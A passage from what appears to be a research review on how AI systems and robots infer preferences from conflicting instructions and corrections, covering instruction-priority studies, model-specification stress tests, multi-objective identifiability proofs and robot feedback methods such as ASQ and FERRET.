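The user therefore usually gets an answer that drops one of their requirements without saying so, and which one may depend on where they typed it. ConInstruct placed the new constraint before or after the one it contradicted, and models were more likely to obey whichever came later. Laddha and colleagues found the reverse when two conflicting lines were in one message: the earlier line won 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, the earlier one lost much of its advantage, and the later one often won. The two studies used different models, and ConInstruct's requests were long writing tasks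 while Laddha and colleagues' were short software tasks, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

This makes inferred preferences less reliable because people often accept an answer without checking every requirement. If the assistant ignores the 120-word limit because of where it appears in the prompt, and the user sends the email anyway, a learner may infer that the user cares more about explanations than about length.

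### Stress-testing a specification

Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Some publish a model specification, which sets out how their models should behave, and use it to guide training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts in OpenAI's specification. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the values in each pair. One request was for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson, which sets creativity against moral instruction.

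This produced more than 300,000 varied scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model rated each answer on each value from 0 (strongly opposes) to 6 (strongly favours). The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for each value, whichever was larger. On more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

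Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the specification, with the majority deciding. An answer failed if the judges considered it either non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row covers 1,000 scenarios:

| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
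| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Unanimous failure was therefore almost five times as likely in scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. It was more than 13 times as likely in the scenarios with the most disagreement as in those with the least (9.7% against 0.7%).

Some of these failures came from contradictions in the specification itself. It required models to assume users have good intentions, but also to avoid providing information that could cause harm. When a request could serve either legitimate research or a dangerous purpose, neither answering nor refusing satisfied both principles.

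### What disagreement proves about a specification

Zhang and colleagues have a reasonable argument for blaming the specification. OpenAI trained all five models to follow the same document, so clear guidance should have made them behave alike. And when five very different answers all fail, it is more likely that no answer could have passed.

But disagreement alone is weak evidence of a contradiction. Even among the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed together in only 9.7%. In the rest, the judges passed at least one answer, so by their reading it was possible to comply. A difficult request could also cause both disagreement and failure even if the specification were consistent.

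The models can also disagree without anything being wrong. In one scenario, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer. Zhang and colleagues think the specification should distinguish better refusals from worse ones, but a developer might be happy to allow both.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that a specification is clear, either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals followed the specification's principles on factual accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues consider them a violation because the specification also told models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Although all five models put accuracy first, that doesn't mean OpenAI had chosen that priority.

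The judges' disagreements may be better evidence of unclear wording, because the judges had the whole document and only had to apply it. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers. In one scenario, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while another failed it for leaving out established science. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most to different interpretations rather than mistakes.

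The scenarios were also deliberately difficult. The results can help a developer find conflicts in a specification, but they don't show how often ordinary users run into them.

### Can an order of priority settle conflicts?

An obvious way to resolve conflicting instructions is to decide in advance which one wins. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's specification does this with a chain of command, in which every policy and instruction has a level of authority and the higher level wins. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, which cover matters such as catastrophic risk, but they can change defaults such as tone.

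Ranking instructions by authority settles many conflicts. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives an example in which a developer tells a model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and a user asks for three. The developer has more authority, so the right answer is one haiku. If the user then complains, a learner can conclude that they wanted three without concluding that the model made a mistake.

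The chain of command is much less helpful when both instructions have the same authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that current methods usually have only a few levels, such as system messages (a developer's standing instructions), then user messages, then tool output. With twelve instructions spread evenly over three levels, 18 of the 66 pairs would still be ties. The email rules all come from one user, so every pair is a tie.

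OpenAI has had a rule for ties as well. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises it as putting explicit instructions before implicit ones, then later ones before earlier ones. Under this rule, the March request to explain every figure overrides the January limit of 120 words because it came later. That gives the assistant a definite answer, but the user may never have intended to drop the limit.

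A ranking also doesn't specify how much of one thing to give up for another, as reward weights can. If length always comes first, a 120-word email with one explanation missing beats a complete email of 121 words, even though most people would accept the extra word.

OpenAI acknowledges that general principles can't settle everything, and that greater intelligence alone wouldn't enable a model to identify the right trade-offs between values. So it identifies likely conflicts between rules and gives guidance on each. For example, models should be warm and should not lie, so OpenAI's specification instructs them to be polite without telling white lies.

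The latest revision relies more on judgment. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that on October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the specification around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and retired most of its detailed style guidance. With fewer rules, there are fewer pairs that can conflict, but the five values can still conflict with each other, and the model then has to judge which matters more in that case.

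### Do models follow the order they are given?

An order of priority makes feedback easier to interpret only if models follow it. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 everyday prompts covering all the text-related parts of the specification. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Another model graded the answers using the specification and a short note on what compliance meant for each prompt. Guo and Wolfe found that the notes made grading more accurate, although in theory the specification should have been enough.

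Those prompts cover much more than conflicts, but *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts directly, with 41 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. When there was no conflict, each of the eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time. When the system message gave one instruction and the user's message gave the other, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most compliant model. One of the five styles of user message imitated an attempt to trick the model, but leaving it out would raise Llama's figure only to about 12%.

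Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of using the system message. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was moved to the system message, but Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often.

Laddha and colleagues found a similar range when a developer's policy came first and a conflicting instruction came later. Among replies that followed one or the other, Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank developers above users, 63% and 76%. The gpt-oss models sometimes followed neither, and including those replies lowers their figures to 35% and 51%.

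They also tried labelling each instruction with a priority number and telling the model that lower numbers win. Time to reason helped. Among Qwen3.5-122B's replies that followed either instruction, it raised the share that followed the higher-priority one from 76% to 95%. But if replies that followed neither count as failures, none of the 14 models was 95% reliable, even with only two priority levels.

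These failures don't directly support the sixth explanation, because the right answer was well defined and the models missed it. But they do weaken the reply to it, because a developer can't assume that models will follow a written priority order, and a learner can't work out that order by watching which instruction the models follow.

Ranking abstract values seems to help even less. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had models rank 16 values, put each model's own ranking in its system message, and gave it dilemmas in which those values clashed. Adding the rankings didn't reliably make the models' choices match them, and Claude models' choices consistently matched them less well than without the rankings in the system message. The paper cites earlier work in which a similar method improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, though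 the two sets also contained different values.

When the models didn't have to rank one value above another, they chose "depends" or "equal" in at least 48% of comparisons, and some did so every time. That may be the sensible answer. OpenAI compares its specification to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings on the difficult ones. A user who calls the email with twenty figures "too long" has given a ruling on that email, but hasn't said what they would want in an email with eight, or in one to the client who queried the bill.

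## Do added objectives and constraints hide preferences or expose them?

More objectives mean more possible motives for each correction, so a user who calls one crowded email "too long" hasn't revealed much. But more objectives also force people to give up one thing for another. The same user's reaction to a different email might reveal whether brevity or explanation matters more to them, but only if they have to choose between the two.

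There are proofs on both sides. They seem to contradict each other, but mostly they describe different kinds of learner.

### Letting people decline to choose

In an ordinary comparison, a person must pick A or B. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four answers: A is better, B is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The fourth suits someone who finds A much safer and B much faster. Researchers usually discard such answers, even though they are evidence that two objectives conflict.

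The model gives every option a separate value on each of $d$ objectives. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between A and B on objective $i$, and $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, the answers get these scores:

- A is better: $\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$
- B is better: $-\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$
- Equally good: $\alpha$
- Can't compare: $\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta$

The scores become probabilities in the same way as in the noisily rational formula. The square root measures how much the objectives disagree, and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the person is to disagreement. Here, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily they give the last two answers. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the values in the paper's simulations, two objectives give:

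| Differences on the two objectives | A is better | B is better | Equally good | Can't compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 and −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

### Why three objectives blur together

These probabilities depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. With two objectives, that is enough to recover both differences. If they add up to 4 and are 2 apart, they must be 3 and 1, though the learner can't tell which is which.

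With three objectives, the probability of each answer isn't enough to identify the differences a person sees between two options. Suppose one person sees differences of 3, 0 and 0, which is one improvement, while another sees 2, 2 and −1, which is two improvements and a sacrifice. Both sets add up to 3 and their squares add up to 9, so they have the same spread, and both people give each answer with the same probability.

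More comparisons don't help. If the true objectives are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the learner could replace them with

$$y_1=\frac{2x_1-x_2+2x_3}{3},\qquad y_2=\frac{2x_1+2x_2-x_3}{3},\qquad y_3=\frac{-x_1+2x_2+2x_3}{3}$$

and every pair of options would keep the same sum and spread. Geometrically, this rotates the objectives around the line on which all three are equal, and any other angle would work too. There is also an ambiguity of scale, even with two objectives. Halving the spread and doubling $\gamma$ changes nothing, so the learner has to know or assume how sensitive the person is to conflict.

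Drago and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated person in a 5-by-5 grid, using 5,000 comparisons per run. With two objectives, reaching a target and reaching the top row, the learner recovered both well. When they added a third, avoiding obstacles, the learned rewards for the other two included part of the obstacle penalty, and the learned top-row objective also rewarded reaching the target.

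The guarantees for a robot's plans also weaken as objectives are added. With two learned objectives, the best plan under any weighting of them is also best under some weighting of the true ones. With three, another plan might do better on every true objective, but by no more than a quarter of the widest range of any objective, provided the learner hasn't set $\gamma$ too low. Above three, Drago and colleagues call the identifiability properties "vacuous". Weightings close to equal still produce sound plans, but with eight objectives this holds only a seventh of the way from equal weights to putting all the weight on one objective.

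### What the four-answer model leaves visible

With varied enough comparisons, the learner can still identify the equal-weight total of the objectives, however many there are. The model builds each objective from known features, so the total is a weighted sum of those features, like the reward in the coffee example. A robot can learn what the person prefers overall but not how that preference divides into separate motives, which it would need to know if the person later asked it to give one of them more weight.

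The limit of three may also reflect this model more than it reflects people. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four answers can't identify an arbitrary number of objectives, but they haven't proved it for other models. Their measure of conflict also has a weakness, because it depends on how far apart the differences are and ignores whether any are negative. When A wins on every objective, a clear preference ought to be likelier than "can't compare", but they can guarantee this alongside their other requirements only for two or three objectives. The learner would get much more information if the person also named the objectives in conflict.

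### When more objectives help

*When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that tries options repeatedly. Each trial gives a noisy score on every objective, and the learner stops once it is confident about which options are best. It needs roughly $T\ln(1/p)$ trials on average to keep the probability of a mistake below a small $p$, where $T$ is a characteristic time that measures the difficulty of the problem.

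Their Proposition 1 compares two definitions of "best". Under the Pareto definition, an option is among the best unless another does at least as well on every objective and better on one. Under the lexicographic definition, the objectives have an order of priority, and the first one on which two options differ decides between them. Suppose there are $M$ objectives, and option A leads by $\Delta$ on the first half and trails by $\Delta$ on the rest. Both options are then best in the Pareto sense, while only A is best lexicographically. The characteristic times are

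$$T_{\text{Pareto}}=\frac{16}{M\Delta^2}\qquad\qquad T_{\text{lex}}=\frac{8}{\Delta^2}$$

With 8 objectives and a gap of 0.5, these are $16/(8\times0.25)=8$ and $8/0.25=32$. For a 5% chance of error, the learner would need at least 21 trials on average for the Pareto answer and 85 for the lexicographic one.

This happens because, with two options, $T$ is 8 divided by the squared distance from the true differences to the nearest ones that would change the answer. The lexicographic answer changes as soon as the first gap closes, at a squared distance of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The Pareto answer changes only if one option loses all four of its advantages, at a squared distance of $4\times0.25=1$, so evidence from four objectives adds up. With only two objectives, both characteristic times would have been 32.

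A single near-tie can reverse this. If A leads by 1 on seven objectives and by 0.1 on the eighth, it is the only best option under both definitions. The lexicographic time is 8, but the Pareto time is 800 because the learner must confirm that A leads on the eighth. Near-ties and uneven gaps seem common in practice. When Xue and colleagues built test cases from ratings of four language models on five objectives, most comparisons under the Pareto definition or a weighted sum were harder than using the single most informative objective.

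The result also depends on seeing a separate score for every objective, whereas a person who corrects with a push judges all the changes together. Xue and colleagues also analyse a learner that sees only one objective's score per trial. By their formulas, the Pareto time in the example with eight objectives would rise from 8 to 64, while the lexicographic time would stay at 32, so the Pareto advantage would disappear.

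Their learner is also given a way to compare the objectives and has to estimate how good the options are, whereas the coffee robot can measure how far each path is from the laptop and has to infer how much the person cares about that distance. So the proof doesn't contradict Drago and colleagues, and it gives little reason to expect that crowding makes corrections more informative. It would be more relevant if a user scored each draft separately for brevity, tone and completeness.

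### One scene or several

Observing a person's choices in a second situation can reveal preference weights that adding objectives to the first can't. If the features are known, a learner can recover their weights from noisily rational comparisons if and only if the differences between options span the feature space, meaning that every nonzero weighted combination of features differs between the two options in at least one comparison. Bower and Balzano (2020) prove this in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* for a model in which people may use different features to compare different pairs.

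Suppose the robot tracks only the laptop and the table edge. In the first scene, the laptop sits near the edge, and a push takes the cup 0.6 further from the laptop and 0.4 further from the edge. In the second, the laptop is in the middle of the table, so a push away from it takes the cup 0.4 closer to the edge. With $\beta = 5$ in the noisily rational formula, three people would choose the pushed path this often:

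| Laptop weight | Edge weight | First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 95% | 65% |

The first scene gives one equation, $0.6w_{\text{laptop}}+0.4w_{\text{edge}}=0.6$, which has infinitely many solutions. For the third person, the second scene adds $0.6w_{\text{laptop}}-0.4w_{\text{edge}}=0.12$, and both equations hold only when each weight is 0.6. A larger push in the first scene wouldn't have determined the weights if it had changed both distances in the same proportion.

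The two scenes wouldn't be enough if a phone sat right beside the laptop in both, because the cup's distances from the two devices would change together.

Drago and colleagues need more variety because their learner has to recover the spread as well as the total. With $k$ features, it needs at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct differences. For eight features that is 36, whereas a learner that recovers ordinary weights could work with eight.

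The person also has to use the features. In Bower and Balzano's model, people compare two options on the features that differ most and ignore the rest, so the condition applies only to the features they use. Bower and Balzano tested the model on comparisons of the shapes of US legislative districts, described by 27 features. It predicted people's full rankings better than the standard model on six of seven test sets. On pictures of shoes it did about as well as the standard model, so whether people ignore the features that differ less may depend on the task.

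### Choosing the scenes

A learner that can design the scenes needs surprisingly few of them. Amin and Singh describe how it could recover the reward of every state of the world, up to a choice of units, if the person never makes mistakes. Suppose the robot could leave a cup in 64 places. The learner pairs up the places and lets the person choose one from each pair. The winners go on to the next round, so the learner finds the person's favourite place in six rounds and the least favourite in another six.

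The learner then gives the favourite place a value of 1 and the least favourite a value of 0. For each remaining place, it offers a choice between leaving the cup there and a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite. Someone who turns down a 60% chance of the favourite to keep the cup on the windowsill, but accepts an 80% chance, values the windowsill at between 0.6 and 0.8. Seven rounds of halving the range fix each value to within 0.01. The learner can test all the places at once, so it needs about 19 environments. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

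However, the learner sees what the person does at every place in each environment, which could mean more than 1,200 choices. Real rooms also can't be adjusted this freely. Amin and Singh therefore consider a learner that can choose only from a fixed set of environments, and show that picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible strategy.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because their noisy expert's choices also reveal how strong each preference is. If the same actions lead to different states in the second environment, comparing the expert's choices across the two shows how much of an action's appeal comes from where it leads. With 100 states and 4 actions, this comparison gives 400 equations for 200 unknown state values, which is usually enough if the actions' effects differ sufficiently.

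The person must also have the same reward in both. If they don't, there may be no single reward that fits both sets of choices, in which case the designer would at least have a sign that something is wrong.

Cao and colleagues point out that environments can differ enough in theory and still be too similar in practice. Suppose the laptop hardly moves between the two coffee scenes, so that the second push changes the distances by 0.6 and 0.38. The two pushes still technically span both features, but if the learner underestimates by one percentage point how often the third person chooses the first push, it will infer an edge weight of about −1.4 instead of 0.6. With the laptop in the middle of the table, the same error would give a weight of 0.55.

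### Constraints can do either

Adding obstacles can expose preferences, and obstacles are among the easiest things to vary. In an example from Amin and Singh, someone in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. They might care only about x, or they might also like square y, which is sometimes on the way. Walls that change the routes can show which is true. Suppose the walls put x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the person goes to y and stays there, they must value y. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least $0.8^7$ times as much as x, or about 21%.

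In simulated mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Adding and removing walls let the learner make comparisons that were not possible in a single maze.

The walls exposed a preference because they changed how hard it was to reach x and still left the person a choice. The vase behind the laptop also exposes a preference while the person can still choose how close to bring the cup, but not once the cup has reached the vase.

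Varying an active limit can recover some of the information it hides. The building manager's 75% cap on the window route made all reward gaps above 1.10 look alike. If the manager raised the cap to 95% on some days, a person with a gap of 2 would choose the windows 88% of the time on those days, which reveals the gap exactly. A person with a gap of 5 would still reach the cap, but the learner could conclude that their gap was at least 2.94. Within a single scene, the rank condition from the first explanation determines whether the options without limits can make up for the information lost from the options with limits.

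### How many more corrections?

Even when the scenes vary enough, more objectives require more feedback, because each correction rules out only half of the possible directions for the weights. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, claim that the number of comparisons needs to grow only in proportion to the number of objectives, $d$. They let a person's weights vary within a range, which they call Pareto-identifiable if a learner can estimate it to within an angle $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-p$, from about $d\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

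They assume that the learner knows how every option scores on every objective, that people choose noisily based on a weighted sum of those scores, and that the differences between the compared options span all the objectives. Using a weighted sum excludes anyone with strict priorities. They acknowledge that feedback on similar behaviours may not meet the span condition, in which case no number of comparisons is enough.

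Their proof doesn't establish the claimed rate, though. It shows that $d\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon'^2$ comparisons keep the error in the model's fit below $\varepsilon'$, and that the error in the weights is then at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon'}$. Getting the weights to within $\varepsilon$ therefore requires an $\varepsilon'$ of about $\varepsilon^2$, which puts $\varepsilon^4$ in the denominator. By this argument, halving the error in the weights could take 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

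The definition is also fairly easy to satisfy, because every weighting in the estimate must be close to a true one, but the estimate need not include all the true ones. A learner that found just one of a person's weightings would satisfy it. To cover the whole range for $d$ objectives, the proof uses about $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ estimates. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10 estimates for two objectives and 10 million for eight. The experiments used only two or three objectives.

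Bower and Balzano give a sounder basis for nearly proportional growth when one person has a fixed set of weights. They prove that about $d\ln(d/p)$ comparisons are enough for a given accuracy if the comparisons stay equally informative about every feature as features are added. If each comparison depends on a single feature, the number rises to about $d^2\ln(d/p)$, because most comparisons then provide no information about any particular weight. Drago and colleagues' bound for the four-answer model grows as $d^3$ when the number of underlying features is fixed, and it covers only how well the learner predicts answers.

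With $p$ at 5%, these formulas imply the following increases when the number of objectives or features goes from two to eight:

| Setting | Growth | Increase in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Known scores and linear weights, as claimed | $d$ | 4 times |
| People use every feature | $d\ln(d/p)$ | 5.5 times |
| Each comparison turns on one feature | $d^2\ln(d/p)$ | 22 times |
| Four answers and unknown objectives | $d^3$ | 64 times |

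The last three rows describe numbers that are sufficient, so a learner may need fewer.

### What decides the matter

How well preferences can be inferred depends less on the number of objectives than on what information the feedback contains. Separate scores for each objective let the learner accumulate evidence about each one, but after a single push or complaint, it has to infer how much each objective contributed. Its success then depends most on whether the trade-offs vary between scenes and whether the person has reached a limit. A learner could therefore infer preferences better in an office where people keep moving the laptop, the phone and the vase than in a tidy one where nothing moves.

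Real people might not behave as the theorems assume, and the experiments don't show whether they do. Losey and colleagues, Drago and colleagues, and Cherukuri and Lala all used no more than three features or objectives. In a better test, people would correct a robot arm that tracks two, four or eight features, and researchers would pay them according to weights that the robot doesn't know. Some participants would correct the robot in the same scene every time, and others in scenes where the objects move. For half of each group, a vase would limit how far they could push the arm. Half would also score each path on every feature. Everyone would give the same number of corrections per feature, and the researchers would then compare the robot's inferred weights with the true ones.

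If extra objectives hide preferences by themselves, the errors should rise with the number of features even when the objects move and nothing blocks the push. If unvarying trade-offs cause the errors, the errors should level off in the repeated scene and keep falling in the varied ones. If active limits cause them, the errors should be concentrated in the weights for whatever the vase kept people from getting more of, and moving the vase should reduce those errors. People paid to care about eight things may attend to them more evenly than they would at home, so the researchers should also have another group bring their own preferences and test the robot's predictions against that group's later choices.

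## Does asking what a correction meant recover the motive?

Moving the laptop between corrections helps a robot work out why someone pushed the cup away from the laptop, but asking the person would often be quicker. Asking should work if the person had a clear motive that the push failed to convey, either because several features changed together or because the person overlooked something. It probably won't produce a single motive when the laptop's owner and the colleague want different things, because they can both answer truthfully and give different answers.

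In principle, asking works well even when there are many possible motives. Eight motives allow 255 combinations, but eight yes-or-no questions, one for each motive, are enough to identify the right combination. One open question would be enough if the person named everything that mattered and nothing else. The harder problems are that people may not be able to do that and that the robot may not know what to ask about.

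### Finding out what someone overlooked

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu set out a method they call Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), released in May 2026. It has five steps:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. Someone who is careful to keep the cup upright will hold it at much the same angle every time. If they aren't thinking about the laptop, the cup may pass close to it once and far from it the next time.
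2. It compares each variance with those of simulated people who were, or weren't, trying to control that feature. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs this comparison to judge what counts as high.
3. It works out which set of features the person most probably neglected.
4. It says that it is uncertain how to handle those features, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
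5. It learns the reward weights from all the demonstrations. It relies on the first batch mainly for the features the person was already attending to, and on the second mainly for the features it named.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cup's distance from the laptop has a variance of 1 when people control it and 4 when they don't. Merker and colleagues found that variances like these roughly follow a chi-squared distribution. If so, a variance of 3 across ten demonstrations is about 49 times as likely if the person neglected the laptop. A variance of 2 is only 1.7 times as likely, so the robot could easily ask about the wrong thing.

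Variance alone can't show whether the person overlooked the laptop or doesn't care about it, because behaviour shows only attention multiplied by weight. The request for new demonstrations is meant to distinguish these cases. With the numbers used earlier, once both people are looking at the laptop, the one who cares about it should choose the path further from it 95% of the time, while the indifferent one should still do so 50% of the time.

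### Four features, then eight

Merker and colleagues first tried ASQ on a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. The arm tracked its distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and the angle of the cup. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations while completely ignoring one or two of these features, then up to five more while attending only to whatever the robot had asked about.

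ASQ learned a person's preferences better than a robot that asked about features at random, whichever single feature the person had ignored. It also did better when the person had ignored two features, though the margin depended on which two. Ignoring height did little harm, apparently because demonstrations that accounted for the other three features were often good on height too.

The researchers then added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, for a total of eight features. ASQ still did at least as well as random questions. But the simulated person didn't care about any of the new objects, so the test added no new motives. A language model, GPT-5.2, had also removed irrelevant features before the robot looked for neglected ones. This filter keeps only what a typical person would consider necessary, so it could remove an unusual motive before the robot asks about it.

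The filter is there partly because the robot considers every possible set of neglected features in the third step. There are 16 sets for four features, 256 for eight and more than a million for twenty. The robot could avoid this search by judging each feature separately, since the method already assumes that their variances are independent. That assumption is doubtful in a crowded room, because features such as the distances to the laptop and the table edge often change together.

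### What happened with real people

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways: the robot just asked for demonstrations, first showed how it would currently carry the mug, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The measure was how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's chosen paths, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of rewards among the test paths.

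Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its plan. The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant (p < 0.001), although the gain was only about 2% of the scale.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the weighting in the fifth step, which the researchers used only when the robot had named a feature. Without the weighting, the same demonstrations lowered quality by 0.017, so they were no better than the rest. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

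A likely reason is that people were less careful about anything the robot hadn't mentioned. When it asked about distance from people, participants' average distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as they did with no guidance. A learner that didn't know about the request could easily mistake this for indifference to the laptop. Asking may therefore help more by letting the learner know what each demonstration was about than by improving the demonstrations.

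The study made asking easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose which feature the robot named, and they always chose the right one. They also told participants to care about all four features, so the study couldn't test whether asking distinguishes indifference from neglect.

Even when the robot asked about the right feature, its question was ambiguous, and participants with the same instructions gave opposite answers. When it said it was uncertain about the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer to it than before. Others kept the arm as far away as they could.

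People shown the robot's plan often misjudged which feature was wrong, so the plan was no substitute for the explanation. Five of the twelve still preferred the plan, as many as preferred the explanation. One said it was easier to fix a path they could see.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues infer the motive without using words. In their method, FERRET (October 2026), the robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the objects around it until the motion becomes acceptable. The path's length and the arm's posture don't change, so neither can explain why the motion became acceptable.

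FERRET learns from feature traces. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) introduced these traces to teach a robot one feature at a time. To teach distance from the laptop, a person starts with the robot's arm directly above it and moves the arm away until they are comfortable with the distance. Every point on the trace should be better than the points before it, so a trace with 31 points, the average in that paper's experiments, gives $31 \times 30 / 2 = 465$ pairwise comparisons. FERRET also accepts traces in which an object moves and the arm's path stays the same.

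Ordinary traces can teach the wrong feature when objects are close together, as they did when Ngui and colleagues put a cup beside the laptop. All four models learned to avoid the place where both objects had been. When only the laptop moved in the traces, one model came close to the right feature, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth couldn't connect the feature with the laptop at all. The model that came close was given each object's position relative to the robot's hand directly, so the right kind of feedback wasn't enough without a suitable learner.

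The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet run a user study. Their traces isolated the laptop because they knew it was the object that mattered. Somebody tidying a real table might move the cup and the laptop together. Moving the laptop alone also takes it away from the cup, so an edit can show which object mattered without showing whether the problem was its distance from the robot or from another object.

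### Asking which features mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people choose between two options and say which features made one better. The learner treats any feature they don't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and assumes they would have chosen the same way if the two options had swapped values on those features.

In the coffee example, suppose the person says that only the laptop mattered. The pushed path gained 0.6 in distance from the laptop, 0.4 in distance from the edge and 0.2 in length. Swapping the last two in every combination gives three more comparisons, and all four hold only if

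$$0.6\,w_{\text{laptop}} > 0.4\,\lvert w_{\text{edge}}\rvert + 0.2\,\lvert w_{\text{path}}\rvert$$

This rules out a person who cares only about the edge and one who cares only about a longer route, which the push alone couldn't do. But it doesn't determine the exact weights, because the edge could still matter up to one and a half times as much as the laptop.

With six features, naming one adds 31 comparisons, while naming all six adds none. In Peng and colleagues' study, where people chose between mushrooms with six features, the method likewise helped most when few features affected the reward. Asking is therefore better suited to cases where a room contains many irrelevant objects than to cases where a person has many motives.

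They also measured the effort involved, using three groups of 12 people. Comparing the mushrooms on every feature took longer than just choosing one (p = 0.03), and people found it harder to describe their preferences that way (p = 0.02). Oddly, a group that did all of this and also described the important features showed no significant increase in time or reported difficulty. With groups this small, that could easily be chance. The researchers gave everyone the preferences to express, so the study doesn't show whether people know their own.

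### The price of detailed answers

A named feature may matter only in some circumstances. A mug's distance from a laptop matters if the mug is full of coffee, but hardly matters if it's empty. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) use separate questions, called contextual feature queries, to learn about this dependence. A person sees two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop, or that there is no difference. The robot learns how circumstances change the importance of each feature before it learns how to trade the features off.

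In simulations this gave up to 15% better accuracy than the alternatives when the robot could ask only a few questions about overall preferences. But it takes many questions to get to that point. Twelve people taught a robot about two features in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes, answering 100 questions on each after 50 for practice. Their ratings of the result improved significantly between 25 questions and 50, then levelled off. At 50 questions per feature, the costs compare like this:

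| Features | Combinations of motives | Yes-or-no questions about relevance | Contextual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 200 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 400 |

Few people would answer 400 questions about coffee. They can save some of the work by saying which features don't depend on context, but the robot can't safely rely on other people's preferences for the rest. Six of the twelve participants roughly agreed on how far to keep a sharp utensil from a person, while the other six had five different preferences.

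### Letting a language model work it out

A language model may be able to clear up some ambiguity without asking the person. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), someone demonstrates a task and gives a vague instruction such as "stay away". The language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path. If the robot arm detoured around a laptop, the model infers that the person meant "stay away from the laptop".

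It produced the right instruction 76.4% of the time, whereas guessing would have been right between a third and half of the time. The clarified instructions also helped it identify which parts of the scene were relevant, raising its F1 score from 0.67 with the vague instructions to 0.78. The score was 0.88 when the instruction had been clear from the start, so asking the person would still have been worthwhile.

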